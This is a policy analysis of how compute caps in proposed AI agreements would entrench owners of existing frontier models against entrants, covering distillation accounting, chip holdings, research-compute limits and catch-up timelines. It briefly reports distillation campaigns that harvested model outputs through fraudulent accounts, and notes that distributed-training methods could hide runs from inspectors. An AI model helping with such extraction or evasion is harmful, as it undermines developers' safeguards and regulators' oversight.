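In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured when distillation uses compute better than ordinary pretraining. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and each student learned from the probabilities its teacher assigned to every possible next token. Distillation beat ordinary pretraining if the teacher already existed or would serve many students, but only up to an amount of compute that grows with the size of the student. Ordinary pretraining was better if the developer had to train a teacher for just one student.

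The owner of an above-cap model already has a teacher for distilling smaller models. An entrant would have to train one first, and the cap would limit that teacher too. But the owner's advantage is limited. In experiments, ordinary training did as well as distillation when given enough data or compute, and a teacher that was too strong for its student sometimes made the student worse. The models in these experiments had at most 12.6 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models.

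Entrants can instead try to buy the teacher's outputs, and even the outputs that a customer sees are worth a lot to a competitor. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI concluded in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that companies doing this develop models significantly faster and spend less on training.

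Owners are making those outputs harder to use. OpenAI withholds its models' internal reasoning from customers, and its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) described an organised attempt to extract that reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data harvested from Claude by 90 to 99%. If the defences keep working, an entrant would need either a legal right to distil or a seller more willing to allow it.

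New developers can enter more easily by building on published weights. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model made by continued pretraining, which starts from an existing model, followed by fine-tuning and a short reinforcement learning run. The recorded training used about 53,000 Nvidia H200 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $106,000 at $2 an hour, not counting tests and failed runs. Developers who take this route start with some disadvantage in capability. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities.

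### Rules for counting later training

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that estimates of training compute usually include only the final pretraining run. A cap that counted compute this way would permit everything described so far. The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, though its threshold triggers extra duties and does not cap compute.

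If a cap used the European total, any further training of a model already above the cap would be illegal. Its owner could not legally improve it or train it to refuse a newly discovered kind of misuse, and a hospital could not adapt an old open-weight model of that size to its own records. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on the platform Hugging Face at the end of 2024, far too many for a regulator to follow. Some allowance for later training therefore seems necessary.

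One proposal is to count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the model's original training compute. The figure is 15% because about 14.4% more pretraining compute lowers a model's prediction error by 2%, roughly the smallest improvement that a test can reliably detect. This is reasonable for a reporting threshold, which was the proposal's purpose, but in a cap it would favour whoever owns the largest model. The owner of Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, could add 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning without it counting, more than seven times an entrant's entire allowance under a cap of 10^25. The 15% figure also comes from pretraining, whereas MiMo-V2.6-Pro gained 14 points from reinforcement learning that used somewhere between 0.4% and 12% of its pretraining compute.

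A fixed limit avoids the first problem. Scher and colleagues set their post-training limit at 10^23 FLOP and count any further training of a model made before the agreement as post-training, so an owner can't escape the limit by calling it pretraining. By their count, 50 to 100 models already exceeded the main cap of 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. They argue that governments can't stop people from using the models with published weights but can prevent large modifications to them.

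A fixed limit restricts larger models more, because training them on each token takes more compute. At eight operations per active parameter per token, 10^23 FLOP allows a model with 42 billion active parameters about 300 billion tokens of reinforcement learning, three times what Xiaomi used. A model with 450 billion active parameters, Nesov's guess for Claude Opus 4, gets about 28 billion tokens, enough for nine of Xiaomi's thirty steps. Entrants that build on old weights would usually have enough compute under the limit. For example, the Indic model's 53,000 hours amount to 3–7 × 10^22 FLOP at the 15–35% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for pretraining and fine-tuning.

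The draft limits each run separately, so an owner could carry out ten runs of 9 × 10^22, each starting from the result of the last. The draft requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve every run above 10^22 in writing, and they could refuse the second or third. A limit on each model's running total would close this loophole without relying on the inspectors' judgement.

### One distilled model under three rules

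None of these limits on later training stops an owner from distilling its old model into a new one. Causal-history accounting is meant to prevent this by counting all the compute behind a model, including the compute used to train its base model and any model that wrote its training data. Aguirre's proposed cap already counts compute in a similar way.

Xiaomi's 9-billion-parameter student model shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose the limits in MIRI's draft applied and both Qwen3.5-9B and the MiMo teacher existed before the agreement.

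| Rule | What counts | Total (FLOP) | Limit (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training limit | The student's fine-tuning | 4 × 10^21 | 10^23 | Legal |
| Post-training limit, including data generation | The fine-tuning and the teacher's work in writing the examples | About 10^22 | 10^23 | Legal |
| Causal history | All of this, plus the pretraining of the teacher and of the student's base | More than 4 × 10^24 | 10^24 | Illegal |

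The last total uses the smaller of Xiaomi's two new models as the teacher. MiMo-V2.6-Flash has 15 billion active parameters and was trained on 48 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With the Pro model as teacher, the total would exceed 7.6 × 10^24. Either teacher would fit under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, but one trained with as much compute as Grok 4 would take fifty times that much.

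The rule has to count a teacher model's full compute toward each student's total, because a student learns just as much from its teacher whether there is one student or a thousand. Owners could argue that a teacher with a hundred students should add only a hundredth of its compute to each. A teacher of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would then add 5 × 10^24 to each student, and a student that needed less than that for its own training would stay under a cap of 10^25. The owner could reduce the amount added to each student simply by making more students.

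### Whether causal accounting could work

The first objection to restricting distillation is that nobody could verify compliance. A model writing training examples does the same kind of computation as a model serving customers, and text carries no reliable mark of who wrote it. Training the student model can also take little compute. Xiaomi's distillation run used less than the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft requires a report. Sixteen H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored, would finish that run in about eight days at 40% utilization.

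This problem is serious, but less so for the companies the rule mainly targets. Few companies own above-cap models with secret weights, and those companies run them in large data centres that inspectors would already be visiting. A regulator could require the companies to log the text their models generate for training, and could protect employees who report missing logs. A determined owner could probably still cheat on a small scale. Causal accounting would be much weaker for above-cap models with published weights, because anyone with a few chips can use them as teachers.

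The second objection is harder to answer. The web now contains a lot of AI-written text, some of it from models above the cap. Under a strict causal rule, a single page written by Grok 4 would add 5 × 10^26 FLOP to the total of any model trained on it. An entrant that collects ordinary web pages could hardly avoid such text, so a rule meant to weaken incumbents would leave their old models in service with no legal competitors.

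Ignoring small amounts of AI text doesn't solve this. Xiaomi's 77 billion tokens of examples equal about 0.26% of the 30 trillion it used to pretrain its largest model, so a rule that tolerated 1% AI text could allow the concentrated distillation it is meant to stop. A regulator could exempt text that provably existed before capable chatbots appeared in late 2022, but entrants would still need newer text to teach their models about recent events and software.

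A better rule would count the teacher model's compute toward a developer's cap when the developer generates text for training or buys it from someone who does, and would ignore AI text that the developer merely finds in public. It would also have to count any text written by the developer's own models, even if found in public, because otherwise an owner could publish its model's outputs and then collect them again.

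Even this version would apply to an entrant that buys outputs from an above-cap model to catch up. Exempting entrants would make the market more equal, but it would also spread the capabilities the cap was meant to contain, because a model trained on those outputs is just as dangerous when a newcomer trains it. Applying the rule to everyone is safer, but it lets the owner keep selling the old model while closing off one of the cheapest ways to compete with it.

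## What large chip holdings are worth when only single runs are capped

If a government deleted every model trained above the cap and made all developers start again under it, a company with many chips would still have an advantage over one with few, because it could do more training runs.

### How many runs a company can make

The number follows from the way an inspector would count compute from hardware:

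runs per year = chips × speed × utilisation × seconds in a year ÷ cap

At 10^15 FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second. In a year (3.16 × 10^7 seconds), they perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for roughly 1,260 runs at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP.

MiniMax is a useful small developer to compare with OpenAI because it had to disclose its spending when it went public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, all of it on rented cloud capacity. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 8,000 H100s for the whole year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About half of OpenAI's compute that year went to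 research and training.

| Chips available for training | FLOP per year | Runs at 10^24 | Runs at 10^25 | Runs at 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10^25 | 13 | 1.3 | 0.01 |
| 8,000 (MiniMax's research budget) | 1.0 × 10^26 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1,260 | 126 | 1.3 |
| 870,000 (half of OpenAI's fleet) | 1.1 × 10^28 | 11,000 | 1,100 | 11 |

The real counts are probably lower, since experiments leave chips idle more often than a final training run does. But the ratio between OpenAI and MiniMax is about 110 to 1 whatever the cap. Without a cap, OpenAI could use that whole advantage to train one enormous model, but a cap of 10^24 or 10^25 would make it train many models the size of MiniMax's instead. A cap of 10^27 would hardly affect MiniMax, which would need ten years to reach it.

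### What many permitted runs buy

The simplest way to use extra runs is to repeat the same run and keep the best model, but this gains little. Suppose luck alone gives otherwise identical models' scores on some test a standard deviation of one point (an invented figure). The best of 10 models will then score about 1.5 points above the average and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, so a hundred times as many runs adds about 1.7 points.

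Experiments are worth more, because a developer can apply what it learns from one run to the next. In the time a small developer needs for one run, a company with 100 times the chips can test 100 data mixtures or training methods and combine the changes that worked.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe how much this helps:

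speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A company with 100 times the research compute of an equally well-staffed rival improves its methods about 8 times as fast, since 100^0.45 ≈ 8. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, suggests that 3.5 times the compute may make research about 1.9 times faster, and the same exponent gives 1.8. Both figures come from models of research rather than measurements of it, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the exponent is right.

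The advantage could grow as AI does more of the research. The figure of 8 assumes equal labour, but a company that runs AI researchers on its own chips gets more labour from more chips. If AI did all the work, 100 times the chips would also provide 100 times the labour, and progress would be 100 times as fast. AI is still some way from doing all the work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), research driven by AI took about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026.

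A large developer could also train separate full-size models for fields such as law, medicine and chemistry. In the earlier pricing example, a capped model was worth 60 to a buyer. If a specialised model of the same size is worth 70 to a law firm, its owner can charge that firm 10 more than the price of a general one. But specialised models are also a small developer's best chance, because it can put its one or two runs into a single field and compete with the large company there on equal terms.

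A developer can also use chips freed from a giant training run to answer customers' questions, or to run its models for longer on each one. The extra computation per question recovers some of the quality lost to the cap.

### Where developers' compute goes and who owns the chips

Most research compute already goes to work that a cap on final runs would not restrict. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6% of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs accounted for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, though MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training compute is uncertain. If a law had prevented OpenAI's final runs in 2024, the company could have used the roughly $500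 million saved to buy 11% more compute for its other research.

Anthropic's more recent figures also show it spending more on compute for research than for serving customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it to serve customers.

The companies with the best models mostly don't own their chips. According to Epoch AI, five American technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) ranks Google first, with around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world total. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta about 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft,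 Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon.

Google DeepMind was close behind OpenAI at the end of 2025 when ranked by chips used instead of chips owned, with about 1.58 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic used 1.19 million, Meta's Superintelligence Labs about 1 million and SpaceX's AI division about 600,000. These estimates have wide ranges, such as 1 million to 2.5 million for DeepMind.

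Newcomers can rent chips, so they need money more than they need a data centre. Google rents chips to Anthropic, its competitor, and SpaceX has begun renting to both, so rivalry alone doesn't seem to stop companies from renting chips to competitors. Long contracts may be a bigger obstacle, because a newcomer can't rent capacity that another company has already booked. Anthropic's filing lists some $800 billion in long-term chip contracts.

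### How much compute a new method takes

Small laboratories can improve their own methods only if some useful experiments are small enough for them to run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested whether this is the case by examining 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, Barnett added up the compute of all the experiments in the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware where the paper gave enough detail.

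Many of the 36 improvements took very little compute. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine improvements used a negligible amount, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently or otherwise needed no large training run to test. A method for predicting several tokens at once used the most, at 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP for the whole paper, so even MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP on each run would not have blocked any of them.

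Barnett also considered two much stricter rules, a limit on the total compute an actor may use in a given period and a limit on the speed of the hardware it may own. He found that about half of the improvements would still have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and that about half would have been possible on eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically. This finding is inconvenient for his employer, MIRI, which wants to slow that progress.

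His count leaves out the experiments that failed. If a laboratory tries fifty ideas, each using similar compute, for every one that works (another invented figure), finding the Transformer would take 1,000 H100s about an hour and a half. Finding the method that needed the most compute would take them about eighteen months, but a company with 100,000 H100s could do it in under six days. The count also leaves out later tests of whether a method still works in larger models, everything that closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret, and all improvements in post-training.

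Experiments are also getting larger. Among those that used a significant amount of compute, usage grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If this continued to 2028, developing a typical new method would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A small company with 1,000 H100s could then run about a dozen such projects a year. A strict cap might slow this growth, because a developer that can't build a larger model has less reason to test whether its methods would work in one.

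The study is more encouraging about what small laboratories can discover than about how often they will. By Barnett's classification, companies produced 29 of the 36 improvements and universities seven, even though most of the experiments used little compute. Some of the companies were small by American standards. One of these, DeepSeek, developed five of the 17 improvements listed for its own model, although Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work.

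Small developers can also copy others' work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes using several times less training compute. Epoch AI still doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold difference in compute, partly because large companies copy too.

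A cap would, however, improve a small developer's chances of catching up by copying a large one's methods. Some methods, including the Transformer, help more as training runs get larger, which today favours the company with the largest runs. Under a cap, everyone who can afford a run of the permitted size gets the same benefit from the same method. A small developer that learns the large one's methods six months late would be about six months behind, but its model would be no smaller. The large company would therefore have a strong reason to stop publishing its methods.

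### Which remedies would narrow the gap

The table uses two hypothetical developers to compare how the proposed remedies would work. The large one has a million H100s, somewhat fewer than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and spends 66% of their time on research. The small one has 8,000 H100s and no customers yet, so it uses all of them for research. The last column uses Greenblatt's formula and assumes both developers have equal staff.

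| Rule added to the cap on single runs | Large developer's research chips | Small developer's research chips | Ratio | Large developer's speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 660,000 | 8,000 | 83 | 7.3 times |
| Research ceiling of 20,000 chips per developer | 20,000 | 8,000 | 2.5 | 1.5 times |
| 15% of each developer's compute | 150,000 | 1,200 | 125 | 8.8 times |
| 15%, frontier companies only | 150,000 | 8,000 | 19 | 3.7 times |
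| Monitoring of holdings above 16 H100s | 660,000 | 8,000 | 83 | 7.3 times |

A fixed ceiling on each developer's research compute narrows the gap most, because it takes chips away from large research programmes and leaves small ones alone. The rule would have to count a company together with its subsidiaries and the start-ups it controls, or the large developer could split itself into thirty-three laboratories of 20,000 chips each. A government that wanted to slow AI as well as equalise it would also have to limit total research compute, because fifty independent developers at the ceiling would together use a million chips, more than the large developer used for research before. The large developer could also use its remaining 980,000 chips to serve customers, which would leave it far ahead in sales.

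The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, wants companies to move compute away from research that makes AI more capable and towards customers and safety research, for reasons of safety (Larsen and Dean, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, November 2026). Each company would log everything its chips do, classify the work and publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check them. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They expect that year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty.

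In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the same project, suggested a stricter rule. Companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety work whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Small developers could at least read and use the published work.

These proposals address a problem that a cap on single runs does not. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) warns of a "software overhang" if governments delay training runs but let research continue. Developers would accumulate better methods that they couldn't yet use at full scale, and AI could advance suddenly once larger runs became legal. By then, the companies with the most chips would have tested the most methods, and they would also be the ones ready to start the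 larger runs.

A percentage limit is a poor remedy for entrenchment, however, because a company with 125 times the chips could still do 125 times the research. The rule could even widen the gap, because the large developer already has customers for the other 85% of its compute, while a newcomer with nothing to sell would have to leave most of its chips idle or rent them out. Limiting the rule to frontier companies solves this, and Dean and Larsen (2026) include an appendix on how to do so in the fuller version of the proposal, on the proposal's website. A government would still have to decide when a growing developer counts as a frontier company, at which point the developer would lose up to 85% of its research compute.

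Auditing errors would also favour large companies. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even against a company that tries to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, the large developer could hide 60,000 chips, more than seven times the small developer's entire fleet.

Another way to slow AI-driven research is to delay companies' use of new models for it. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider caps on research compute about as good as such a delay, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A delay would probably narrow the gap somewhat, because the leader would have to wait to use its newest model for research. A newcomer without such a model would lose nothing, unless the rule also stopped it from renting the leader's.

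Limits on unmonitored chips, such as the 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft, have less effect on competition. Scher and colleagues would have governments locate all larger holdings and consolidate them in declared facilities, but a company with a million chips would keep all of them. This mostly inconveniences small holders. A university group with 24 H100s would have to move them into a declared facility or give up eight, whereas the large company's chips are already in big data centres.

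Sixteen chips would still allow a lot of research. Barnett could determine the hardware for 23 of his 36 improvements, and only seven of those needed more than 16 H100s. All seven were methods for training large models across many chips, which someone with 16 chips has little use for. MIRI's draft would ban some of this research. The other remedies also all require monitoring, because a regulator can't enforce a ceiling on research compute without knowing who has the chips.

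The draft's caps on chip production would do more to preserve the gap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. The chips a company owns today will therefore soon be a small part of the world's total, and a newcomer with enough money can buy some of the new ones. If production stopped growing, existing chips would matter for longer, and the newcomer would depend more on buying or renting from the companies that already hold them.

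## Fixed, falling and rising caps and who can catch up

An above-cap model earns its owner extra profit only until entrants can match it. How soon that happens depends on how fast training methods improve and whether the government keeps the cap fixed, lowers it or raises it.

### A formula for catching up

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Suppose it cuts the compute needed g-fold a year, while the cap grows r-fold a year. An entrant that always trains at the cap then gains as much each year as if it had multiplied its compute by g × r. If the old model used R times the original cap, the entrant matches it after this long:

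years to catch up = ln R ÷ ln(g × r)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Grok 4 used 500 times MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, so R is 500. MIRI's draft puts g at 3, as the research group Forethought points out in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*.

If the cap stays fixed, r is 1 and the entrant catches up in about 5.7 years (6.21 ÷ 1.10). If the cap doubles every year, catching up takes about 3.5 years. If the cap falls threefold a year, the entrant never catches up, because each year's better methods only offset the smaller run.

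In the earlier pricing example, the owner of an above-cap model earned 40 a year from each buyer. If that margin shrinks evenly until the entrant catches up, the owner collects a total of about 113 per buyer under the fixed cap and 69 under the doubling cap. Under the falling cap, it collects 40 a year per buyer for as long as the cap lasts. Starting the cap at 10^25 instead of 10^24 lets the entrant catch up only about two years sooner.

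The formula assumes that the old model never improves, that entrants learn of new methods at once, and that a new method helps small and large runs equally. The first assumption is false if the owner can keep training it. If further training were worth a doubling of the old model's compute every year, catching up would take about 15 years instead of 5.7. Delays in learning new methods matter less, because under a fixed cap they postpone catching up only by the length of the delay. The third assumption is the hardest to check, and if it is wrong, the catch-up time could change by years.

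### How fast methods improve when runs stay the same size

Estimates of g are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The error bars on published estimates range from 1.1 to 300. Researchers usually infer the rate from the compute, release dates and test scores of past models, but developers often keep the compute secret and tests soon become too easy to be useful. Some estimates also assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false.

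These figures are also hard to apply to a cap, because developers made most of this progress while their training runs were growing, and some methods help large runs more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured this by training small language models of two designs, the Transformer and the LSTM it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A group of later improvements to the Transformer helped models of different sizes about equally, but not by much.

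Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to the typical large run of 2023 and estimate that progress since 2012 had cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that reduction came from two changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. For a run of only 10^16 FLOP, progress over the same period may have cut the compute needed by a factor of 20, or about 1.3-fold a year.

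Forethought uses the same research to compare increasingly large training runs with runs held at 10^18 FLOP between 2017 and 2025. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months when runs grew and about every 13 months when they stayed fixed. Almost all of the gain at fixed size came from the Transformer, and developers can't count on another invention like it.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Fixed cap | Cap doubles every year | Cap falls threefold every year |
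|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold (bottom of the published error bars) | 65 years | 7.9 years | Never |
| 1.9-fold (Forethought's 13-month doubling) | 9.7 years | 4.7 years | Never |
| 3-fold (MIRI's draft) | 5.7 years | 3.5 years | Never |
| 10-fold (best guess in Epoch AI's article) | 2.7 years | 2.1 years | 5.2 years |

The slow rates may be too pessimistic for a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of what that cap allows, and an entrant at 10^24 would already get most of the Transformer's benefit. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on better data and left out reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's article attributes much of recent progress to better data, partly because models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

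Another comparison in the same article involves training runs much closer to the size that matters here. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does far better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, although both took about the same training compute. GPT-3 used roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of MIRI's cap. From the history of OpenAI's models on this test, the article estimates a two- to fivefold rate of progress a year, at which an entrant under a fixed cap would match Grok 4 in four to nine years. That seems the most reasonable range, though it rests on a single test. The estimated rate might also be too fast under a strict cap, because part of the gain from better data comes from text that stronger models wrote, and a rule that counted those models' compute would put such text out of an entrant's reach.

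Progress could also stall before the entrant catches up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a deliberately extreme model in which better methods stop raising capability once they get ahead of the available training compute. If anything like that is true, a fixed cap could leave entrants' models permanently less capable than the old model. Raising the cap would then help entrants in two ways, by allowing a larger training run and by letting better methods raise capability again.

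Gundlach and colleagues add that a method of this kind may look unimpressive in small experiments, so a limit on compute would make it harder to discover. This qualifies Barnett's finding that about half of the improvements he studied needed no more than eight H100s, because a small laboratory under a cap may invent a method as important as the Transformer and fail to notice how good it is.

### Why some advocates want the cap to fall

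Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in 2023 for a ceiling on training compute that governments would lower as training became more efficient. The purpose is to keep the capability of new models constant. In the formula, that means setting r to 1 ÷ g, the case in which entrants never catch up, so the schedule itself entrenches old models if they stay in service.

It also requires governments to know g, the rate at which training methods improve. If they cut the cap to a third of its level each year and methods improve tenfold a year, new models keep getting better and match Grok 4 in about five years. If methods improve only 1.9-fold a year, the best new model the cap allows gets worse every year, and the lead held by the owner of an old model grows without the owner doing anything.

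A falling cap also gets harder to enforce. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell threefold a year would be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years. The sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could exceed that in about a week. The government would have to start inspecting small groups of chips it had left alone, most of which belong to universities and small companies rather than incumbents.

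MIRI's own draft, written two years later, has a fixed cap that governments can change during negotiations or afterwards. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and setting it too high could be disastrous. They expect models trained with 10^24 FLOP to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect.

Safety and competition conflict directly here because the same progress that lets entrants catch up also makes legal training runs more dangerous. The conflict is weaker while entrants are still behind. A government could hold the cap fixed until new models match the old ones, then begin to lower it. Entrants would still get their four to nine years to catch up, and legal training would produce nothing more capable than existing models. The danger would grow in another way, because a dozen companies would have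 such a model instead of three or four, and any of them could misuse it or let someone steal it.

### What a ban on better methods does to entrants

MIRI's draft instead deals with the danger by restricting research on better methods. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that progress depends on compute, data and algorithms, so if governments control only compute, AI will keep improving through the other two. Some research would also undermine the agreement itself. For instance, better ways to train one model across many scattered chips would help people hide large runs from inspectors.

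To enforce the ban, governments would have to watch people as well as chips. Eight H100s are enough for a good deal of this research, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. He estimates that the researchers who matter number in the thousands or tens of thousands. His 28 possible verification methods include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, resident auditors and software that checks a company's code. AI systems that do research would be harder to find than human researchers, because anyone can copy them.

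Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. In Greenblatt's formula for the speed of software progress, cutting both labour and compute to a tenth also cuts the speed to a tenth. If effort fell to 10%, the yearly improvement would therefore drop from 3-fold to about 1.12-fold, and an entrant under a fixed cap would need 57 years to match Grok 4 instead of 5.7. If effort fell to 1%, the entrant would need more than 500 years. These numbers come from a speculative guess and a simple model, but even if the ban were several times less effective, the old models would keep their lead for well over a decade.

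Scher and colleagues intend this result. The ban would also apply to incumbents, but the owner of the best model can make money without improving it, whereas an entrant needs better methods to build a comparable one to sell.

Forethought doubts that the ban is as necessary as the draft suggests. If most past progress depended on growing training runs, a fixed cap would itself slow progress, and the case for policing research would be weaker. This is a fair objection, but entrants would have difficulty catching up either way. If Forethought is right, they would catch up slowly even without a ban. If progress is really as fast as tenfold a year, the safety argument for a ban is much stronger, and the ban would stop entrants who could otherwise have caught up in less than three years.

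An outsider could overtake the old models only by finding a method efficient enough to do so on modest hardware. That would suddenly end the incumbents' lead, and preventing it is one of the main reasons for the ban.

### Raising the limit and publishing the research

The AI Futures Project instead recommends raising the limit. In its scenario, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues announced in *AI 2040* (2026), the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. In *Plan A*, as the project calls its recommended course, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders in the meantime.

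Plan A limits what models can do, and both countries raise that limit at the same rate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. They train better models fairly quickly in the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s when models are about as capable as the most brilliant people. Most of the improvement is supposed to come from more compute, while regulators hold back new methods. According to Forethought, the largest training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP today to 10^32 in 2035.

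That is about 4.6-fold a year. If training runs started at 10^26 and grew at this rate, they would pass Grok 4's total in about a year, even without better methods, so owning a model from 2025 or 2026 would soon be worth very little.

Chips would matter far more. A run of 10^32 FLOP would take eight billion H100s a full year at 40% utilization. Future chips will be much faster, but no start-up could pay for such a run by itself. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million at $2 per H100-hour. If the cap started there and doubled every year, a run at the limit would cost only about $15 million at today's prices when entrants caught up with Grok 4. The slower schedule keeps the old models ahead for longer, but a small company can afford to train at the limit the whole time.

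Plan A is meant to help newcomers by opening up the research. Under the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, companies would do their research in monitored data centres and publish almost all their algorithms, code and experiment records. Model weights and some training data would stay secret. Anyone could buy computing time in the same data centres and get the same access as the companies' own researchers, including the right to run experiments on partly trained models. Companies could no longer protect their lead with secret methods, and the slow pace would give others time to use the published research.

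The plan's main argument for openness is that outside experts could check the companies' safety claims, which would help governments regulate better. Its second argument is that companies and governments would find it harder to abuse their power. Helping competitors is not the plan's first aim.

The Transparency Plan very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects with full publication, 47% if auditors published only edited reports, and 14% if researchers had to stay inside the data centres. Much of the progress that would not leak lies in large datasets. A legal entrant would probably learn at least as much as a secret project. If it learned only those shares and discovered nothing itself, the 5.7 years under a fixed cap of 10^24 would become about 8, 12 or 40 years. Openness would therefore help entrants under a fixed cap as well, provided the law still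 allowed research.

Publication could also reduce the amount there is to learn, because a company that has to share a discovery at once has less reason to pay for it. Plan A counts this as an advantage because it weakens the incentive to race. Being first by a few months may still be worth something. Forethought also thinks methods would be hard to hold back while runs kept growing, because larger runs make the best methods more obvious. At today's scale, for example, even a bad Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM.

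The political obstacle is probably more serious than the technical ones, because the Transparency Plan needs the agreement of those who would lose most from letting others catch up. The plan predicts opposition from leading AI companies and much of the American executive branch. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by an employee of the evaluator METR, says that the companies would lose most of the value of their intellectual property and that the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China.

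### Who is ahead when the limit ends

An agreement also needs a rule for ending. Scher and colleagues would keep theirs until AI development can go ahead safely, with no set end date. An agreement could instead fix a period in advance and set up a new organisation at the start. By the end of that period, the organisation would specify what evidence of safety is enough to relax the limits. Countries could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

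Each option gives incumbents an advantage. A known end date lets a company with money reserve chips and prepare a large run for the first legal day. A safety test has no date to prepare for, but the companies with the strongest models and the largest safety teams are best able to produce the evidence and influence what counts as enough evidence. Open access like Plan A's would weaken that advantage, since outsiders could study the same models.

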